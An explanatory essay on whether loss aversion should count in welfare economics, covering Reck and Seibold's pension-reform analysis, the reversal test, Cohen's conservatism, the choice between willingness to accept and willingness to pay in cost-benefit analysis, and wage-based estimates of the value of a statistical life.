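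The proposal works best for voluntary trade and is less helpful when a government makes one decision for everyone. For example, a new road may remove the opportunity to live on a quiet street and create the opportunity to work in a distant town. Neither set of opportunities contains the other, so someone still has to judge which is worth more.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) examines Sugden's criticism that economists assume a rational agent hidden inside each person. Thoma calls the criticism powerful but suggests economists may be able to answer it by rethinking what a measure of welfare is for.

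### A formula with a switch

Reck and Seibold express the disagreement about loss aversion as a single number that the person judging a policy has to choose. In their model, someone divides their income between a good x and everything else, y. They choose the combination with the highest value of

u(x) + y + v(x, r)

Here u(x) + y is the ordinary benefit of what they have, and v(x, r) is gain–loss utility measured from the reference point r. Their welfare is

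u(x) + y + π × v(x, r)

Gain–loss utility counts in full if π is 1, and is treated as an error and ignored if π is 0. The person behaves the same way in both cases, because π describes someone else's judgement about their welfare.

Suppose a worker chooses how many days to take off each month, giving up $50 in pay for each. The first bit of time off is worth $100 a day to them, and this rate falls by $10 with each day taken. Without gain–loss utility, the worker would take five days. But this worker sees eight days as normal, and each day short of eight adds a feeling of loss worth $20, so they take seven.

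An employer could persuade the worker that six days is normal. Or it could pay a $20 bonus for each extra day worked and recover the cost through a fixed charge. The table compares the results with taking five days off and feeling no loss:

| | Days off | Cost of taking too many days off | Feeling of loss | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight days seem normal | 7 | $20 | $20 | −$20 | −$40 |
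| Six days seem normal | 6 | $5 | $0 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Eight days seem normal, with a bonus | 5 | $0 | $60 | $0 | −$60 |

Changing what seems normal makes the worker better off whether π is 0 or 1. The bonus makes them $20 better off if π is 0, because it corrects a mistake, but $20 worse off if π is 1, because it leads them to give up days they had good reason to keep.

Reck and Seibold prove a more general version of the first result. If the value function has no diminishing sensitivity, a small change in the reference point has the same direction of effect on welfare whether π is 0 or 1. The effect of a small change in r, when the person is not exactly at the reference point, is

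−(1 − π) × vₓ × xᵣ + π × vᵣ

where vₓ and vᵣ are the changes in gain–loss utility per unit of x and r, and xᵣ is how much the person's choice of x responds to r. If π is 0, only the change in behaviour matters. If π is 1, only the change in the feeling of gain or loss matters, since the person was already choosing what was best for them.

For taxes and bonuses, the answer depends on π. In their *Supplemental Appendix*, Reck and Seibold show that if loss aversion is an error, a tax can correct it by offsetting the extra weight people put on losses. The $20 bonus does this in the example. If loss aversion is a real preference, such a tax has nothing to correct.

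### A pension reform that depends on the answer

Reck and Seibold applied their method to retirement in Germany, where the normal retirement age for people born in 1946 was 65. These workers were about 30 times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65 as the pattern at nearby ages would suggest, although the pension rules gave them a financial reason to wait. Reck and Seibold explain this by loss aversion about leisure, since workers who see retirement at 65 as normal feel working longer as a loss.

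They simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raises the normal age to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for working past the normal age from 6% to 10.44% a year. The effects, in euros per worker, are:

| | Normal age of 66 | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Worker's consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
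| Burden of working longer | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total if π = 0** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Feeling of loss from working longer | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from a later normal age | +7,946 | 0 |
| **Total if π = 1** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

The larger bonus is a good policy if loss aversion is an error and a slightly bad one if it is a real preference. As Reck and Seibold (2025) note, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks one option above another only if the first is better at both values of π. The later retirement age meets this criterion, but the larger bonus does not.

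The two possible results for the bonus differ greatly in size. Reck and Seibold allow only 0 and 1 for π, but gain–loss utility could also count in part. Because workers' behaviour does not depend on π, the total falls in a straight line as π rises, and it stays positive until π reaches about 0.94. An official who thought 0 and 1 were equally likely to be right would expect an average benefit of about €3,800 per worker. The choice of π matters more for how large the bonus should be, since the best rate in the simulations is 20.4% a year if π is 0 and 7.8% if π is 1.

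The case for a later retirement age is also less secure than the table suggests, because workers may be loss averse about income as well as leisure. If they see the income from working until 66 as normal, those who retire earlier will feel poorer. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of the people who retire at the normal age because it serves as a reference point would otherwise have retired earlier. At 13%, the benefit of the reform falls to €2,713 if π is 1, and at about 18% it disappears. The 13% estimate depends on strong assumptions about when people would otherwise have retired.

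In practice, a later normal age usually means a smaller pension for people who retire before it. When the simulations include that cut but not loss aversion about income, the average worker loses €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1, while the pension system gains about €10,000 per worker. The published version, Reck and Seibold (2026), claims positive welfare effects only for "local increases" in the normal age. A government could not keep raising welfare by announcing later and later normal ages, partly because few workers would believe that an age such as 80 was a normal time to retire.

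### Telling a preference from a mistake

Choosing π would be easier if researchers could identify which choices were mistakes. One way to look for mistakes is to show people their conflicting choices and let them revise them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could change the choice or withdraw their endorsement of the rule. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

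A similar test for loss aversion would show people the two versions of the Rotterdam gamble side by side and explain that the final sums are the same. If someone then took the gamble in both versions, we would have better reason to think their earlier refusal was a mistake. If they turned it down in both, their caution would look more like a preference. But people might revise their choices only to seem consistent, and some would probably still want to treat the two versions differently.

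Bernheim and colleagues compared three other methods, using choices between a sure sum and a gamble. They looked for "improvable" choices, meaning those that a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect calculation would have made differently. The gambles were as often slightly better as slightly worse than the sure sum on average, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure sum half the time. The three methods gave conflicting answers:

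| Method | Result | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether people understood the options | People chose the sure sum 75% of the time when they described the options correctly and 67% when they made errors | Misunderstanding does not explain it |
| Ask how confident people are | People chose the sure sum in 43% of low-confidence choices and 78% of the others | Taking the gamble is more likely to be the mistake |
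| Look for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk | People chose the sure sum 76% of the time with risk, and the matching option 64% of the time without it | Caution is a mistake |

Each method has weaknesses. The test of understanding missed about a quarter of the plain errors in tasks without risk. Low confidence often had little to do with mistakes. In half of the risky choices where people explained their doubts, a main reason was that the option they had picked was risky, and someone can be sure that a gamble is the right choice while being unsure that they will win. The pattern in tasks without risk came mainly from people who thought those tasks were risky.

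These results are a reason not to rely on either of the last two methods to show that loss aversion is a mistake, although none of the tasks involved losses. Oprea's comparison of lotteries with riskless mirrors uses the last of these methods.

Better methods would not settle every case. Bernheim and colleagues argue that researchers can find evidence that someone misunderstood the options or failed to pick the best one for their purposes, but can't prove that a person who understands all the consequences has the wrong aims. If an owner refuses $5 for a mug because they wrongly expect to miss it for months, evidence about feelings can show the mistake, but an owner who knows they will miss it for a day and still wants $10 has not made that mistake.

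Bernheim and colleagues also think that wrongly judging a good choice to be improvable is worse than missing a bad one, particularly when that judgment would justify overruling people. This is a reason to respect loss-averse choices unless there is specific evidence of a mistake. But it doesn't help when two of a person's choices conflict, because no policy can respect both.

### The reversal test

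The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad overall, we should ask whether they think reducing it would also be bad. If they do, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's main example was raising human intelligence, but the test also applies to electricity. A customer who rejects both a more reliable supply at a higher price and a less reliable one at a lower price may have a good reason. Perhaps they bought equipment that suits the present supply, or the company chose the present level after years of adjusting it to what customers wanted. But it would be a surprising coincidence if two similar groups with very different supplies both had the best one.

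Some people defend the present level of intelligence by pointing to the cost or risk of changing it. Bostrom and Ord added a second test for this argument. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and that doctors offset this with a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to keep intelligence at its old level. Anyone who would accept this increase but opposes an equal increase from the present level needs to explain the difference.

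Loss aversion can be a reason to oppose a change and also to oppose its reverse. Whether a town replaces a park with a library or a library with a park, the people who used the old one lose something. If gain–loss utility counts toward welfare, their distress is a reason against the change. But the distress may fade, and people who arrive later won't feel it, so it isn't evidence that the town will be worse for everyone who ever lives there.

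### Other reasons to give losses extra weight

People can be right to weigh losses heavily even if they are not loss averse, because money usually matters more to those who have less of it. An analyst should count this effect whether π is 0 or 1, since it depends on how much money people end up with, not on how much they started with.

To separate this effect from loss aversion, we can follow someone whose income falls from $50,000 to $40,000 and then returns to $50,000. On the logarithmic curve, the fall takes away 0.223 and the recovery adds it back. If the person also counts losses double, the fall takes away 0.446, so they end up 0.223 below where they began, although their income is the same. The dispute about loss aversion is over whether to count that remaining 0.223 in judging welfare.

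The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason in *Rescuing Conservatism*. He argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, not just to maximize total value. On this view, getting a slightly better painting would not justify destroying a fine one. Cohen did not think that this reason always outweighs others, and he did not use it to defend injustice.

Cohen's argument differs from loss aversion, although the two are easy to confuse because both favour keeping what we have. The argument gives nobody a reason to refuse a coin toss for money, since one banknote is as good as another. It also doesn't depend on who owns a thing. Selling a mug leaves the mug intact, so the general reason to preserve valuable things does not count against the sale. Cohen did recognise that people can value a thing for its place in their own lives, as Cohen valued an old eraser and would not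 have wanted to replace it with an identical one. An owner who feels this way about a mug has a reason to keep it that a new owner would lack.

The two ideas also differ over things that nobody expects to lose. Suppose a new airport would destroy an ancient wood. A resident who has never heard of the wood cannot feel its destruction as a loss from their reference point, but on Cohen's view they still have a reason to regret it. That reason would remain even after the people who knew the wood stopped missing it.

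Critics can object that Cohen's view gives too much importance to accidents of history, because if something else valuable had existed instead, we would have had the same reason to protect that. Cohen could accept this and still hold that we lose something when we destroy a valuable thing, even if something else would have been better from the start.

Someone who demands a very large sum to accept the airport might be loss averse, or might share Cohen's view of the wood. Setting π to 0 should remove only the effect of loss aversion. Dividing the sum by λ would also reduce the part that reflects Cohen's view.

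## Which price to use when a policy takes something away

Suppose a developer wants to drain a wetland and build on it. The 100,000 households nearby would pay $400 each to keep it, or $40 million in all, but would demand $1,600 each, or $160 million, to give it up. Draining it is worth $100 million to the developer.

Cost–benefit analysis, a standard method for judging public projects, adds up in money what a change is worth to everyone it affects. Draining the wetland brings a net gain of $60 million if the analyst uses the residents' WTP, but a net loss of $60 million if the analyst uses their WTA.

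A ratio of 4 is realistic for a wetland. In 1974 Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown reported that bird hunters would pay $247 on average to preserve a wetland for ducks, but wanted $1,044 to accept its destruction. The choice of measure changes the decision only when the value of draining to the developer lies between the residents' two prices. If draining were worth $30 million to the developer, or $200 million, both measures would lead to the same decision.

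### Who holds the right

If the residents have a right to the wetland, the developer must buy their consent, which would cost $160 million, so the developer gives up. If the developer has a right to drain it, the residents must pay at least $100 million to keep it. They would offer only $40 million, so the wetland is drained. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of surveys that ask people to put a price on such things, therefore says the correct measure depends on who holds the relevant property right.

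Two classic tests for public projects disagree in the same way. Nicholas Kaldor asked whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Draining fails this test because the developer's gain would not cover the residents' compensation. John Hicks asked whether the losers could pay the winners to drop the change. Draining passes his test because the residents could not pay the developer enough.

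The law often settles who has the right. But if the town is debating a new law on wetlands, the right itself is in dispute, and the analysis becomes circular. Keeping the wetland looks efficient if the residents are given the right, but draining it looks efficient if the developer is, so the town can't use the analysis to decide which law to pass.

### The case for WTA

Residents who lose the wetland and receive $400 each are worse off by their own account, because they would have refused that sum. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, argues for this reason that WTP is the wrong measure of environmental damage and that the correct one is the compensation people require. Brown and Gregory (1999), in *Why the WTA – WTP disparity matters*, add that using WTP where WTA is appropriate tends to undervalue environmental assets.

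The argument is sound if a household needs $1,600 to be as well off as before. If people overestimate how much they will miss the wetland, a smaller sum would be enough. That would be a reason to lower the WTA figure, but not to choose $400 in particular.

A rule that always used WTA for losses and WTP for gains would also favour whatever exists today. It would protect the wetland from the developer, but if the developer had drained it last year, the same rule would value restoring it at only $40 million. Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, avoid this by measuring gains and losses from the state people regard as normal or expected. Drivers stuck behind an overturned lorry see a clear road as normal, so removing the lorry ends a loss, and the right measure is what they would accept to have it left there. By the same reasoning, the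 residents' $160 million would be the value of restoring the wetland as well as of keeping it. Knetsch (2015), in *The Curiously Continuing Saga of Choosing the Measure of Welfare Changes*, concludes that current practice is likely to understate the value of projects that reduce losses.

Knetsch and colleagues also deny that adapting to a harm changes which measure to use. Someone who has learned to live with a disability may suffer less from it, which lowers the sum they would demand, but they may still consider good health normal. It also does not matter whether a harm is predictable. Drivers know that accidents happen but still regard arriving safely as normal.

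A survey of transport experts and students has been cited as evidence that reference states persist. Respondents compared two equally costly projects that would save the same travel time. One would end a detour that began when a bridge failed, and the other would improve a road. Both groups strongly preferred to end the detour. They may have seen it as a continuing loss, or they may have thought that a government has a duty to repair what it once provided.

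Knetsch and colleagues use the example of an assault, arguing that what a victim would pay to avoid a beating understates the harm because not being beaten is the normal state. Their conclusion is right, but their reason is doubtful. Someone whose partner beats them every week may have come to expect it, and we would still not measure the harm by what they would pay to make it stop. The victim's right not to be beaten explains this better than their expectations do. There is less agreement about who has a right to the wetland, and both sides may have expected to get their way.

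### The case for WTP

Income limits a person's willingness to pay (WTP). Defenders of WTP see this limit as a safeguard, because under willingness to accept (WTA) a single resident could block a project by asking for a billion dollars.

This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that $400 is the true size of the loss. An extra $1,600 is about 3% of a $50,000 income, so many households could afford to pay that much more for the wetland if they wanted to. The ceiling also limits how much a poor household's loss can count, however badly the household needs what the policy takes away.

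A more serious objection is that WTA surveys are unreliable. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 households ask for $800 each, and the other ten, who object to selling nature at all, each ask for $80,800. The average is $1,600. Leaving out those ten answers would reduce the total for the town from $160 million to $80 million and change the verdict.

Leaving such people out can bias the estimate, because some of them may care about the wetland more than anyone else. In a 1987 survey about pesticides by Viscusi, Magat and Huber, which Knetsch and colleagues describe, people demanded almost nine times as much to accept a small extra risk of injury as they would pay for an equal reduction. Only about a quarter of participants would accept any price cut in return for more risk, so the ratio applies only to a minority.

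Residents may also overstate their WTA if they hope to receive the money. Brown and Gregory want environmental managers to take WTA seriously, but they acknowledge a lack of credible methods for estimating it.

WTP surveys have similar faults. Residents who think the developer should pay may answer $0, although the wetland matters to them. Others may promise large sums that they never expect to pay. Surveys are still hard to avoid, because no market records what people would pay to preserve a place they never visit. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* calls these "nonuse values" real and warns that ignoring them could significantly understate total losses. Unreliable answers are therefore a reason to check both figures, and they justify preferring WTP only if its errors are smaller.

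The last argument for WTP is that part of the gap comes from haggling, confusion or fear of a bad deal, as experiments with mugs and candy suggest. For the wetland, the gap is $120 million, and WTA would have to fall by more than $60 million to favour the developer. If these influences affect only WTA, they would therefore have to explain more than half of the gap to change the result.

But they probably affect both prices. If half of the gap is spurious and that half is split equally between the two prices, the corrected WTP is $70 million and the corrected WTA is $130 million, so the developer's $100 million still lies between them.

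### Losses on the other side

The people who pay for a policy lose something too. Suppose a public road threatens the wetland, and routing the road around it would add $100 million to local taxes. An analyst who uses WTA compares the residents' $160 million with the taxpayers' $100 million and chooses the detour.

But the taxpayers would be giving up money they would otherwise have kept. If a dollar taken in tax weighs as much as two dollars received, the extra tax weighs as much as receiving $200 million. The residents' loss weighs as much as receiving $160 million, so the road should now go through the wetland.

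Taxes may not always feel like a loss, since people may treat an expected bill like planned spending. The example shows only that an analyst who gives extra weight to losses must do so for everyone's losses. A company that bought land with permission to build may be counting on the profit, and workers may be counting on the jobs it promised.

One way to treat both sides alike is to ask residents how much extra tax they would pay to prevent the damage. They then compare one loss with another, and the extra weight they give each may roughly cancel out. But asking this implies that residents have no right to the wetland, which they may resent if they believe it is already theirs.

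### What governments recommend

Most official guidance favours WTP, largely for practical reasons. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys could measure damage to nature that people value but do not use. The panel answered in 1993 that they could, under strict conditions. It accepted that compensation was the correct concept for damage already done, but recommended asking about WTP as the conservative choice.

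That advice suited lawsuits over oil spills, where an inflated estimate would make a company pay too much. When the decision is whether to permit damage, a low estimate is not cautious in the same way, because it makes the damage more likely to go ahead, and the damage may be irreversible.

US agencies analyse new regulations under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the Office of Management and Budget. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the office issued a new version on 9 November 2023 and applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump directed the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the September 2003 version in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The office rescinded the 2023 version that February.

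The 2003 circular says that economists generally consider willingness to pay (WTP) the most appropriate measure, and treats willingness to accept (WTA) as a valid alternative. It acknowledges that the two can differ greatly even when income has little effect, but notes that WTP is easier to measure.

The US Environmental Protection Agency gave the same practical reason in its 2000 guidelines, quoted by Knetsch and colleagues: analysts generally use WTP "because it is often easier to measure and estimate". The agency revised the guidelines most recently in 2024, and WTP remains its usual measure of benefits. Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recognises surveys of both WTP and WTA for things without a market price. The standard British value for preventing a road death comes from surveys of WTP for small reductions in risk.

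Willingness to pay is easier to measure than willingness to accept compensation. That would be a good enough reason to use it if the two figures were close, as economists once expected. For goods such as wetlands they are far apart, so an analyst who uses willingness to pay because it is easier to measure is also deciding, without saying so, who has a right to the good.

### Surveys that ask both questions

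The choice of measure may already have affected large decisions. Knetsch and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Krupnick and Portney, which valued better health by what people would pay for it and suggested that controlling air pollution around Los Angeles would cost more than it was worth. A WTA figure might have reversed the result, but we can't tell without an estimate.

Knetsch and Zong put all four of the measures described earlier to 135 students at a Chinese university. The students valued a change in the risk of having a bicycle stolen on campus, always between 5% and 15%. The survey described one of these as the long-standing level, to make it the reference point:

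| Long-standing risk | Present risk | Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Pay to cut the risk to 5% | ¥20.19 | ¥12 |
| 15% | 5% | Pay to avoid a return to 15% | ¥16.53 | ¥11 |
| 5% | 5% | Accept a rise to 15% | ¥41.59 | ¥30 |
| 5% | 15% | Accept going without a return to 5% | ¥46.49 | ¥30 |

On average, the willingness-to-accept figures are 2.4 times the willingness-to-pay figures. A university deciding whether better locks and guards were worth ¥30 per student would get opposite answers from the two kinds of question.

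Knetsch and colleagues take the results as support for choosing the measure according to the reference state. The results fit that view, since students gave higher values when 5% was normal. But all the students for whom 5% was normal answered a WTA question, and all those for whom 15% was normal answered a WTP question, so the higher values could come entirely from asking about compensation. Separating the two explanations would require also asking some students what they would pay to return to a normal 5%, and others what they would accept to stay at a normal 15%.

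### The price of a fatal risk

For policies that save lives, governments often rely on wages instead of surveys. Suppose 10,000 workers each need an extra $800 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. Together they receive $8 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use such estimates to decide how much a safety rule is worth.

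Extra pay for taking a risk looks like WTA, but a safety rule reduces risk, and the standard measure of that benefit is WTP. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) point out in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* that if the two differed by the average ratio of 7.2 in Horowitz and McConnell's review, a value of life of $7 million would have to fall to about $1 million. Many safety rules would then cost more than they were worth. Knetsch and colleagues, however, regard an early death as a loss from the normal state, so they consider wages the better basis in principle and expect WTP surveys to value life too low.

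Kniesner and colleagues looked for the gap among American men who changed jobs between 1993 and 2001. A man who moves to a more dangerous job accepts money for the added risk, while one who moves to a safer job may give up pay for safety. The researchers matched each man's industry and occupation to fatal injury rates, which averaged about six deaths per 100,000 workers a year. They then estimated how wages changed when risk rose and when it fell, allowing for differences in age, schooling, occupation and other characteristics.

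Their estimates for men who changed jobs at some point, in millions of 2001 dollars per statistical life, include:

| Method | Moves to riskier jobs (WTA) | Moves to safer jobs (WTP) | 95% interval for WTA ÷ WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in wage growth, one-year risk | 6.5 | 6.6 | −1.0 to 2.8 |
| Changes in wage growth, three-year average risk | 7.1 | 12.7 | −0.3 to 1.4 |
| Changes in wages, one-year risk | 10.4 | 5.8 | −1.5 to 5.0 |

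Kniesner and colleagues prefer the first two methods because some people's pay grows faster than others' regardless of the risks they take. They found no statistically significant gap by any method, and concluded that agencies can reasonably use wage data to measure WTP for safety. They suggest that workers know the job market better than experimental participants know a pricing task, and that people may become less attached to a tiny difference in risk than to a mug they are holding.

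The paper's title claims more than the data can support. In the third row, the results are compatible with a ratio of 5. Even the narrower intervals are doubtful, because the usual approximation for a ratio is unreliable when the denominator could be zero, as it could in the first row, where the interval for WTP runs from −$3.1 million to $16.3 million. Fieller's method is suited to such ratios. If we apply it to the published standard errors and treat the two estimates as independent, the ratio has an upper limit of about 4.3 in the second row and no upper limit in the first.

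Wage data might also fail to show a gap between WTP and WTA that exists. Suppose one worker would pay $2 million per statistical life for more safety and needs $8 million to accept more risk. For another, the figures are $8 million and $32 million. If the market rate is $8 million, the first can move to a riskier job and the second to a safer one. A researcher would see $8 million in both directions, although each worker's WTA is four times their WTP. Kniesner and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the observed rates set only an upper limit on WTA and a lower limit on WTP. Workers whose WTP is below the market rate and whose WTA is above it have no reason to move, so a study of job changers misses them.

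There is also a dispute about whether dangerous jobs pay more at all. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), cites the economist Peter Dorman's work for the view that no evidence shows workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. Kniesner and colleagues did find higher pay for greater risk when they combined moves in both directions, and their main estimate had an interval of $1.1 million to $14.3 million. But among men who stayed in their jobs, their estimates were either negative or too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The wage data are therefore weak evidence that WTA and WTP are equal, and even the value of $8 million is uncertain.

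### Why doubling WTP is not a correction

Doubling a WTP figure to estimate WTA can lead to the wrong decision, even if WTA is the right measure. The reason for doubling would be that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. For the wetland, this gives $80 million, which is less than the developer's $100 million, so an analyst would recommend draining it. But the residents' actual WTA is $160 million, so the wetland should be kept if WTA is the right measure.

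Treating λ as the ratio of WTA to WTP is a mistake. The λ of about 2 comes mostly from other kinds of choice, such as small bets, and among Americans λ from bets did not predict the gap between a person's WTA and WTP for a lottery ticket. Knetsch and colleagues do write WTA as λ times WTP, but they use λ as a name for the gap, whatever causes it.

Doubling can also count loss aversion twice. If the owner of the $5 mug gives losses double weight but doesn't treat spending money as a loss, they would already pay $10 to keep the mug. Doubling that gives $20, twice what they would accept to give it up.

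Even if someone found the right multiplier, officials would still have to decide whether to use it. An official who regards loss aversion as a mistake has no reason to adjust the residents' figure for it. One who regards it as part of welfare should apply the multiplier to taxpayers' losses too, and doubling the values on both sides doesn't change which is larger.

If a survey can ask residents about compensation directly, the analyst can report both prices and state who would hold the right under each. If only the $40 million figure is available, the analyst can still calculate the ratio needed to save the wetland, which is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5. The median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's review was 2.6, and ratios for public goods tended to be higher, so an official who thinks the residents hold the right should not approve the drainage based on their WTP.
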